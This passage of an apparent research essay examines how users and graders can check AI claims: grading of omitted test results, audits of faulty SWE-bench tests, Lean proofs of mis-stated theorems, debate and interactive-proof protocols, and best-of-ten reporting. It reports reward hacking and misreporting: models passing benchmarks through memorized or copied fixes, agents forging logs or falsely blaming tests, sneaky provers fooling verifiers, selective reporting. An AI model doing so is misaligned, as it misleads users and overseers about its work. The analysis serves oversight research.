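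Jin and colleagues tried several ways of improving the guesses. In one task, they multiplied the payoffs by ten, and receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. In another, they showed players how often everyone in the session had reported and skipped each number. This was enough to work out the right guess, but the guesses didn't improve.

Guesses were much more accurate when players got feedback after every round. In the last 15 rounds, players who switched roles at random without feedback guessed an average of 2.09 after a blank, when the truth averaged 1.67. Players who switched roles the same way but saw the true number after each round guessed an average of 1.50, when the truth averaged 1.46. Senders also disclosed more with feedback, reporting 2s 50% of the time over the whole session, compared with 43% without it.

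Evidence from markets suggests the same thing, although it is harder to interpret. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), whose work Jin and colleagues summarise, studied films that studios withheld from critics until release. These films tended to be worse, and audiences didn't fully allow for that. A studio obviously has a film to show, so missing evidence can't explain its silence. Many restaurants also didn't post their hygiene grades until the law required it. This could be because customers trusted them anyway, or because customers didn't know the restaurants had grades.

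### What a grader has to do

A rater who never learns which model outputs left out a failed test is in the same position as the receivers without feedback. If she scores a report that gives no test result as if the program had passed three or four tests, training will teach the model to omit any worse result. The experiment suggests that warning her about omissions, or showing her statistics on them, might do little. Showing her the hidden result after each rating would probably help more.

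The sceptical reading, the obvious rule for an automated grader, is unfair to agents that have no log, because here it gives zero to every report without one. At $p=0.5$, scoring silence at zero produces an average squared error of 0.167. Scoring it at the equilibrium estimate of 0.41 produces 0.057, the lowest error possible with any score for silence. Rappoport cites a more general result from earlier work that in at least one equilibrium, the receiver does as well as she would if she could commit to her responses in advance.

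These figures are based on a fixed share of agents with logs, but training can change that share. If any agent can get a log by running the tests, scoring silence as zero encourages agents to run them. Once every agent runs them and attaches the result, the error disappears. If the tests sometimes can't run, the same rule penalises agents for faults in their tools and gives them a reason to forge a log. The grader can avoid this by running the tests itself or by accepting the test software's record of a failed run.

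### Whether AI firms gain from checkable output

Ordinary users depend on developers wanting their models to show evidence. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, doubts that developers will. Hila argues that AI firms profit from usage, which a model can attract by sounding fluent and confident and by agreeing with people. Competition should in principle still push firms towards verifiable disclosure, as it does Grossman's sellers, because users want reliable answers and can go elsewhere. But users have to do the checking, which takes the most effort when they know little about the subject. A firm may therefore gain more from cues of trustworthiness than from output that users can check, and Hila expects this incentive to grow as more people use AI.

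Hila argues this in prose and offers no data. The paper's equations describe how users move between checking and delegating, and how the benefits of delegating change as more people do it. None of them gives a firm's profit from cues or from evidence, so the claim that cues are more profitable is an assumption about the market rather than a result of the model.

The laboratory results make the assumption plausible for some products. Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work for cereal that should be crunchy, because buyers notice at once if it isn't, but less well for the fat content of salad dressing, which they can't taste. A program that crashes when the user opens it is like the cereal, and a firm whose model hides such failures will probably lose customers. An invented detail in a summary of a long document is more like the fat content, because the user may never discover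 it. If Hila is right, firms should put more effort into checkable output for the program than for the summary.

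## Which model claims can be checked, and what tests and proofs establish

Disclosure puts pressure on a sender only if a true claim can be backed by evidence that a false claim could not have. Language models make many kinds of claims, and few fully meet this condition. The table lists the usual check for nine kinds, the resources it requires, and whether it is sound (no false claim passes) and complete (every true claim can pass).

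| Claim | Check | Cost | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant checks every step | Usually little computing, but writing the formal proof can take long | Yes, for the formal statement | Yes for formal proofs, but a correct proof in prose has to be translated first |
| Program behaviour | Run tests | Seconds to hours, plus the work of writing the tests | Only for the inputs tried | Only if the tests demand nothing that the request left out |
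| Calculation | Repeat it with separate software | Usually very little | Yes, if the formula and inputs are right | Yes, if the computer can finish it |
| Quotation or citation | Find the source and compare | Minutes if the source is open | For the wording, but not for what the source supports | No, because some genuine sources are closed or lost |
| Empirical fact | Consult records or measure again | Minutes to years | Only as far as the records or instruments are right | No, because many events leave no record |
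| Forecast | Wait for the outcome | Days to decades | Yes for a precise "it will happen", but one outcome can't test "70% likely" | The same |
| Report of the model's own actions | Compare with a log that the model can't alter | Little if the log exists | For actions in the log | No, if some actions went unlogged |
| Report of its own reasons or confidence | Change the input and see whether the answer changes, or compare stated confidence with results | Many runs | No | No |
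| Value judgement | None, except for the facts behind it | Depends on those facts | No | No |

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. A model may need a long search to find the factors of a large number, but the user can confirm them with one multiplication. Claims that something doesn't exist are harder to check. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but a passing test doesn't rule out bugs on other inputs. Confirming that nobody has published a result before would require searching the whole literature.

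Some checks cover less than the user wants to know. Looking up a citation can reveal that it was invented, but a genuine quotation may not support the model's point. Users can check that one design runs in half the time of another, but not that it is "better".

A model's account of its own reasons is hard to check because the user sees only how its answers vary with the input. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a job applicant and cites lack of experience. The user can add five years of experience to the application and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it changes, experience mattered, but something the model left out, such as the applicant's age, may have mattered too.

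Stated confidence is hard to check from a single answer. A model that says it is 90% sure and turns out to be wrong may still have reported its confidence accurately. The user has to compare many answers with the facts, and she then learns how accurate the model's stated confidence is on average rather than for any one answer.

### What a passing test establishes

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that identifies leap years, and the agent writes this:

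```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function returns "true" whenever the year is divisible by four. The agent tests it on 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and it gives the right answer each time. But century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the function wrongly returns "true" for 1900 and 2100.

The four passes establish that the function works for those four years. To conclude anything about other years, the user needs a reason to think that the tests would have exposed a fault. If a program is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, then $n$ tests chosen at random all pass with probability

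$$(1-e)^n.$$

The leap-year function is wrong for three years in every 400, so ten random tests miss the fault 93% of the time, and a hundred miss it 47% of the time. The user would need about 400 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. A single test of 1900 would find it, but only someone already thinking of the century rule would choose that test.

Running the function on 400 consecutive years would certainly expose this fault. The calendar repeats every 400 years, but passing that test wouldn't prove an arbitrary function correct, because the function might behave differently outside the range tested. To rule that out, the user would have to read the code and reason about it as well as test it.

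A log of the test run proves the claim "all four tests pass" but is only weak evidence for the claim "the function works".

### When tests reject correct work

Benchmarks for coding agents usually treat the two claims as one. SWE-bench, a widely used example, gives a model an open-source project's code and the text of an issue, such as a bug report. The model must write a fix without seeing the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a fix counts as solving the issue if tests that failed on the old code now pass and tests that passed before still do. The tests come from the projects, where developers wrote them to validate one particular change.

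SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. Many faults remained after that review. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

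The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for a task from the code-checking tool pylint import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes one bug in a function, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

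The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It equals about 82 of the 500 problems. If no others were faulty, a model that solved all the rest would score about 84%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, so real improvement could raise scores only a little further.

Incomplete tests can also reject a correct fix. The agent can then truthfully blame the tests, but a dishonest agent can make the same excuse for a broken fix. Suppose half of an agent's fixes are correct, and the tests reject every wrong fix and one in five correct ones. Of 100 fixes, 60 fail, and 10 of those are correct. An agent that blames the tests after every failure is therefore right one time in six.

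When a fix fails its tests, an agent's claim that the tests are wrong becomes more credible as agents improve. If 90 of the 100 fixes are correct, 28 fail the tests, including 18 correct ones, so the agent is right to blame the tests nearly two times in three. This may partly explain why OpenAI found so many faulty tests among problems that a strong model kept failing.

An agent whose correct fix fails the tests is in the same position as an agent that has no log. The user can check the agent's explanation for the failure, and in the pylint case anyone who opens the tests will see the unexplained name. But few users could repeat a review that needed six engineers for each problem.

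Showing the agent the tests beforehand would make the check more complete, since the agent could use the expected name and would lose much of the excuse. It would also make the check less sound, because the agent could more easily write code that satisfies the tests and does nothing else.

### When tests accept wrong work

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the public set). Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%).

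Some tests had the same faults as before, such as enforcing unstated details. Others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified this insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the agents' review found.

Both figures may be too low. The filter relied partly on studying failed attempts, so it could miss tasks whose tests accept wrong fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which lenient tests were the most common fault. In many cases, the tests barely checked the required behaviour. A random sample avoids the filter's bias towards tasks with failed attempts, although OpenAI had more reviewers for each task.

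The pass rates also suggest that models were passing tasks they shouldn't have. The rate for leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% of 731 tasks is about 587. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 work properly, so a model that passed 587 must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is still 56.

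Lenient tests can explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or known the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

OpenAI found similar evidence that models had memorized tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning identified the software version that had introduced that name. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task and its fix when given only the task's ID number.

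A fix that a model remembers may still serve the user who wants that bug fixed, but passing the tests this way is poor evidence that the model can fix a bug it has never seen. Lenient tests are a bigger problem for training. If a half-finished fix earns the same score as a complete one, the score gives training no signal to favour the complete one, and the agent can attach a genuine log of passing tests to either.

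### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, even when there are infinitely many and no set of tests could cover them all. But a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader who can follow it, and readers miss mistakes. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the statement and the proof are written in a formal language that a computer can process. Every step must apply a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem according to fixed rules.

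Lean can check a proof without having to find it. A small program called the kernel goes through the finished proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. Most of Lean's software is outside the kernel, including the commands that search for proofs and fill in routine steps. A bug in those commands might produce a bad proof, but the kernel would reject it. People who want to trust the result can therefore concentrate on the kernel, which is small enough to examine closely.

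The same arrangement works for language models. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician, a model or a random search wrote it, so the user doesn't need to know whether the model is honest or how it found the proof. An accepted formal proof is the closest thing a model can produce to what economists call a verifiable claim.

The user needs to know what the proof assumes. An author can mark a gap in a Lean proof with the placeholder `sorry`, or add a new axiom, which could be the theorem itself. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, so a careful check will reveal either one.

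A model with a correct argument may be unable to supply a formal proof. Someone has to translate the argument into a formal language such as Lean, which may not yet have the definitions the argument uses. The *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, run by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, mostly accepts problems that users can state with definitions already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, plus perhaps a page of setup. A missing formal proof is therefore weak evidence that the argument is wrong.

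### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether the formal statement matches the author's prose description of it. A faulty claim can therefore pass if the fault is in the specification, which formally defines what the proof or program must satisfy.

Twin primes show how small the fault can be. These are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. In symbols, the conjecture is that for every number $N$ there is a larger $p$ such that $p$ and $p+2$ are both prime:

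$$\forall N\ \exists p\ \bigl(p>N \ \wedge\ p \text{ is prime}\ \wedge\ p+2 \text{ is prime}\bigr).$$

Suppose a model announces a verified proof of the conjecture, but its formal statement has "if … then" where the first "and" should be:

$$\forall N\ \exists p\ \bigl(p>N \ \Rightarrow\ (p \text{ is prime}\ \wedge\ p+2 \text{ is prime})\bigr).$$

This is easy to prove by taking $p=0$. Since $N$ is a whole number from 0 upwards, $0>N$ is never true, and in logic an "if … then" statement holds whenever its "if" part is false. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem contains no information about twin primes.

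A careful reader can see the mistake in the formal statement, or can test the statement by changing it into something known to be false. Replacing $p+2$ with $p+1$ makes the prose claim false, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The formal version still has the same easy proof, so something must be wrong with it.

Longer statements are harder to check this way. A theorem about fluids may depend on the author's own definitions of a fluid, a solution and a smooth starting condition, and a fault in any of them could make the theorem trivial. A hypothesis that nothing can satisfy also makes it trivial. Another language model can translate the formal statement back into prose for comparison, but this check is unsound because the translation may give the likely meaning instead of the actual one.

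Training can make the problem worse if a model writes its own formal statements. Rewarding every proof the kernel accepts favours statements that are easy to prove, including ones that are too weak. The Lean leaderboard avoids this by having people review each problem statement before it enters the benchmark. A tool named comparator then checks the submitted solutions automatically.

### Programs with proofs

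A proof assistant can also check programs. The model writes code and a proof that the code meets a specification for every input the specification covers. If the specification for the leap-year function had included the century rule, the model could not have proved that the faulty version met it.

Writing the specification takes care even for a simple task. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. If she adds that the output must be as long as the input, a program that returns only zeros satisfies both conditions. She also has to require that every number appear in the output as often as it does in the input. The program then has to sort, but the specification doesn't limit how long it may take. A program that tried every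 possible order until it found the sorted one would also meet the specification, and 20 different numbers have more than two quintillion orders.

The user can test a specification before relying on it. If the specification is for sorting and the input is 3, 1, 2, she can check that it rejects an empty list and three zeros as outputs, and that it accepts 1, 2, 3. Trying wrong outputs tests whether the specification is sound, and trying the correct one tests whether it is complete. She learns only about the cases she tries.

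Verified code has reached commercial software where good specifications exist. Lean FRO lists a July 2026 report from Microsoft Research on using Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Cryptography suits this method because published standards define exactly what each algorithm must compute. A request to "make the checkout page easier to use" has no comparable definition, so a model can't prove that its code fulfils it.

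### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published two sets of mathematical results in 2026, which differ in how much a computer had checked. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the August set, presents ten results from an internal model, which also wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. The document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean can check that the much shorter formal statements match the claims instead of following every page of argument.

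On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, again from an unreleased model. This time, Lean formalizations covered only about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some unformalized results might contain faults.

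OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Lean is good at catching such mistakes because its kernel rejects an argument that depends on the wrong sign, provided the formal statement matches the claim.

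Readers have to check for themselves any proof that hasn't been formally verified. OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems in February, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Its October release needed far more review. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

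Formalization moves much of the work of checking from the reader to the sender. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model took about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and 17 more to formalize and verify the solution. This is one case by the company's own account, but it suggests that formalizing a solution can take much less time than finding it.

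A missing certificate is a less reliable warning sign than a missing log, because formalization isn't always that easy. Some results may use mathematics that Lean's library doesn't yet cover, and OpenAI says it will add more formalizations, so readers can't tell from a missing certificate whether a manuscript is correct or faulty. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some of the unverified proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

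If OpenAI continues to formalise the results, the manuscripts that remain unverified should become less trustworthy on average, because faulty arguments can't pass verification. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have given reviewers a set of results whose logic they didn't need to check, and left the doubtful ones for later.

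Certificates also leave several of OpenAI's claims unsupported. The company said that no one had made progress on the main result for the problems in its August release in at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. That complaint would be fair even if the proofs were flawless, because a Lean certificate contains no evidence about what others had already published.

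Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so the published families of results cover only a small part of what it tried. Readers can use that total to judge how often the model succeeds, but they can't tell which kinds of problem it fails on without seeing the failures.

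## Checking answers through opposing models and interactive proofs

Most questions people ask language models have no formal version that a proof assistant could check, but a user may still be able to check an answer she couldn't have worked out herself. She can set two models against each other, giving each an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Or she can ask a single model random questions, designed so that a false claim will probably fail at least one.

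### Senders with opposing interests

A sceptical user can get the truth from one agent by treating silence as bad news, but the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were too trusting to do this well. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between informed parties could make up for a decision maker's lack of sophistication. They found that competition alone is not generally enough, but it can work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare.

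Suppose a second agent reviews the program from the ten-test example. It has the same log but gains when the user's estimate is low. The user is naive, so she averages over every count that the evidence allows and infers nothing from silence. Without the log, she would estimate 5.5. If two tests passed, the first agent keeps quiet and the reviewer attaches the log to lower her estimate. If seven passed, the first agent attaches the log to raise it.

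Partial evidence doesn't help either agent for long, because whenever the estimate is wrong, one of them gains by correcting it. If there are seven passes, the first agent might prove only that there are at least five, which raises the estimate to 7.5. The reviewer can then prove that there are at most seven, which lowers it to 6. The first agent can reply by proving that there are at least seven, leaving seven as the only possible count.

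Gentzkow and Kamenica, two economists who extended this model, say the condition holds when every state of the world has a sender who wants it known. Two agents that both want a high estimate don't meet this condition. With two passes, both stay silent and the naive user estimates 5.5. A coding agent and its reviewer could end up in this position if their developer rewards both whenever a task closes, and adding reviewers with the same reward wouldn't help.

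The welfare condition works for a similar reason. If the user is trying to maximise the parties' total welfare, any mistaken decision leaves at least one party worse off than the right decision would, so that party has a reason to show its evidence.

### Debate between models

In the example, the user can read the log as soon as either agent produces it, but many answers rest on arguments too long for her to read. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models through debate, in which one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to settle.

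Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that if a person could verify an answer by reading a complete written argument for it, even a very long one, then two competing models can lead her to the right verdict while she judges only a fixed number of steps. The honest model does little more work than the task itself requires, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

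In the simplest version, model A writes out every step of its argument. Model B flags one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so judging an argument of 100,000 steps takes no more work than judging one of 100. If A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by carrying out the steps itself. B has no error to flag if every step is right.

People often disagree about whether a step is right, so another version has A predict their opinions. In the paper's example, A reviews studies of caffeine and learning, excludes one as flawed, and predicts that three quarters of raters would agree. If B objects, raters examine the study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. This reduces the amount of human judging only if small changes in the raters' opinions have little effect on the final answer.

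Some experiments support using two models. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites studies in which human and model judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposing answers than when the judges questioned a single model. In those studies, the single model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which is probably more often than a good model would choose to.

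### Arguments too tangled to judge

The 2023 theorem requires A to write out the whole argument. Earlier forms of debate avoided this by letting A split a claim into smaller claims and B choose which one to pursue. But A can split a false claim so that neither model can find the false part.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A computer can quickly tell that a huge number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, and A claims that it is prime. A divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. B knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. If B picks one at random, nine times in ten the claim will be true and A can defend it honestly.

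The two models' interests are completely opposed here, but B can't produce the evidence that would settle the matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments also appeared without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

In their protocol, A, the prover, still divides up the claim, and B, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, and the prover loses if it gets the direction wrong.

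In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator no longer needs to know which claim is false to reject the whole argument.

This makes it harder for an honest prover to win, since the estimator can also cast doubt on the parts of a correct argument. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being misjudged, the conclusion changes with probability at most

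$$\rho\varepsilon.$$

If two thirds of studies favour a drug, the claim that most studies favour it has $\rho=4$. The argument from ten ranges has $\rho=10$, because a mistake about any one range overturns it. The protocol gives up completeness to keep soundness, so it rejects a true claim if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it.

The guarantees would be hard to use at scale. With $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest prover's average reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, which is 1/256 for $\rho=4$ and three levels. The estimator's errors must stay well below that for the reward to distinguish honest answers from dishonest ones. The bound on the estimator's work also grows more than eightfold with every subclaim added to a round. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition and the main theorem.

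### Checking a matrix product

A user can check some answers without a second model. Suppose she gives a model two square matrices, $A$ and $B$, and it returns a matrix $C$ as their product. Freivalds published a method in 1977 that lets her check $C$ without multiplying $A$ by $B$. She picks a vector $r$ by setting each entry to 0 or 1 at random, then compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is right, the two always match.

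For example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. If she picks $r=(0,1)$, then $Br=(6,8)$ and $A(Br)=(22,50)$, but $Cr=(22,51)$, so the claim fails. The vector $(1,1)$ also reveals the error, but $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$ don't, because they multiply the faulty column by zero.

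A wrong product of any size fails at least half the time. Let $D=AB-C$, and suppose its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ isn't zero. Fix every entry of $r$ except the $k$th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the $j$th entry of $Dr$ by $D_{jk}$, so the result can't be zero both times. At least one of the two choices therefore exposes the error. After twenty rounds with fresh vectors, a wrong product survives with probability at most

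$$2^{-20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. Each round of the check takes three million, so twenty rounds take 60 million, or 6% as many. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, but small matrices are faster to multiply directly. For 20-by-20 matrices, twenty rounds take about three times as much arithmetic as direct multiplication.

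The user has to choose her vectors after the model has committed to $C$. If the model could predict that she would use $(1,0)$, it could put anything in the second column and still pass the check. For the same reason, a grader that reuses the same random checks throughout training may reward answers that pass only those checks.

### One model and a human judge

In Freivalds' check, as in an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests a claim by a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. A false claim will probably fail whatever the prover does, so the verifier doesn't need to know the prover's motives. Computer scientists have found interactive proofs for a vast range of problems, but the general results apply only to tasks with exact mathematical definitions, not to those that depend on a source the verifier can only consult, such as human judgement or the web. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave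 this limitation as the reason for adding a second model in their 2023 work.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for a way to use a single model instead of two, because debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Earlier work had shown that one model can't be enough for every task of this kind. If the result depends on every human judgement being right, the verifier has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust tasks, where the result stays the same if a small share of the judgements change.

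Suppose a result stays the same even if 5% of the judgements behind it are wrong. To change the result, a model has to falsify more than 5% of them, and a user who checks 60 at random will find a false one about 95% of the time. Sixty checks are enough whether the model relied on a thousand judgements or a million. The full protocol also requires the model to prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

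Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, because human judgement is unreliable and an important result shouldn't depend on a few opinions. Their argument is persuasive for a literature review, but less so for a legal contract, which is one of their examples. The 2023 debate paper mentions companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas. A contract with one disastrous clause would pass most random checks, and the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate would exclude contracts like this. Full debate has an advantage for such documents, because the opposing model can point to the clause.

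### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train models to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to judge solutions, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that it would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that would fool it. As Zhang and colleagues note, the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, and people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes.

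This kind of training improves checking on average, but doesn't guarantee a limit on how often a new kind of false answer will pass. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed a stricter approach, the self-proving model, which must prove each answer to a fixed verifier through an interactive proof. The verifier must be hard for any prover to fool, while the model only has to succeed on most of the questions it is likely to get.

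Suppose a self-proving model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and can prove 90 of those answers. The user accepts the 90, with only a tiny chance of accepting a wrong answer, and rejects the five correct answers the model can't prove. An ordinary model with the same accuracy would give her all 95 correct answers, but she wouldn't know which five of the 100 were wrong. As Chen and colleagues point out, the work on self-proving models covers computations that already have interactive proofs, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

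### When a conversation counts as a check

Zhang and colleagues study a more familiar situation, in which a person questions one model about its answer. They set conditions under which the conversation justifies accepting the claim:

- The claim is definitely true or false, and stays fixed during the review.
- Each check that counts has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies.
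- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, even if the model tries to confuse her.
- She sets the amount of evidence she needs in advance, rejects the claim if any check fails, and stops when her time runs out.

Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person executes it correctly. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most

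$$\bar q=1-c(1-q).$$

To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, she needs enough passes to bring the product of these bounds below 0.05. This guarantee holds even if the model is dishonest. But she can accept a true claim only if the model gives usable replies, and each extra round adds another chance that a bad reply or human error will make her reject it.

With Freivalds' check, $q$ is one half, so a person who makes a mistake one time in a hundred needs five rounds. The conditions can be much harder to meet for a conference schedule. Suppose the schedule must satisfy 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. A schedule with a single conflict fails a round only about 1% of the time. If she reads the entries correctly nine times in ten, she needs 332 rounds, and would do better to go through the whole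 list once. Freivalds' check needs fewer rounds because a random vector tests many entries of a matrix product together, while each draw from the list tests only one requirement.

The organiser could settle for a weaker claim, that fewer than a tenth of the figures in a model's report are wrong. For a report with 500 figures, comparing 29 of them at random with the original records is enough to test this at the 5% level, provided she makes no mistakes. However, a report with 5% of its figures wrong would also fail this test more than three quarters of the time.

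Few ordinary conversations meet these conditions. A user who asks "are you sure?" gains no evidence, because the model can answer "yes" whether or not its claim is true. Follow-up questions about whatever looks suspicious may well find errors, but the chance that they will is unknown, and the model's replies can steer her away from the weak points. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing checks prompted by the conversation with random ones. Every passed check then earns the same credit, but that credit is small because the method assumes that only the random checks could have exposed a false claim. The method doesn't apply to matters of taste, contested judgements or claims whose evidence is unavailable.

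Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questioned another without any prescribed checks, much as a user might. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers without change, and 67% of its right ones. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance did not indicate that an answer was correct. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the same 513 questions, it accepted 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. Both models differed from the first pair, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a better questioner from that of a better answerer.

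## Misleading with true statements

A report can pass every check described so far and still mislead. Those checks test whether each claim is true, but they don't show the reader how the sender chose which true claims to include. Psychologists call misleading someone with true statements "paltering".

### The best of ten runs

Suppose an agent runs a benchmark ten times, and each score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, but it reports only its best run. All $n$ runs score below $x$ with probability $x^n$, so the best of them averages

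$$\int_0^1 x\cdot n x^{n-1}\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For ten runs, this is 0.91. The agent can attach an unaltered log of its best run, and the user will find nothing wrong with it.

A user who knows that there were ten runs can correct for the selection. Suppose the benchmark has no maximum score, and she knows that luck moves each run by up to half a point above or below the agent's true average. The best of ten runs then beats that average by 0.41, so she subtracts 0.41 from the reported score. If she doesn't know the number of runs, the same report of 0.91 could mean very different things:

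| Runs behind the report | Estimate of the agent's average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.42 |

Users can't solve the problem by guessing how many times an agent ran the benchmark. If they assume that every agent reports the best of ten runs, they underrate an agent that runs it once by 0.41 on average. That agent then has a reason to run the benchmark nine more times and report only its best result.

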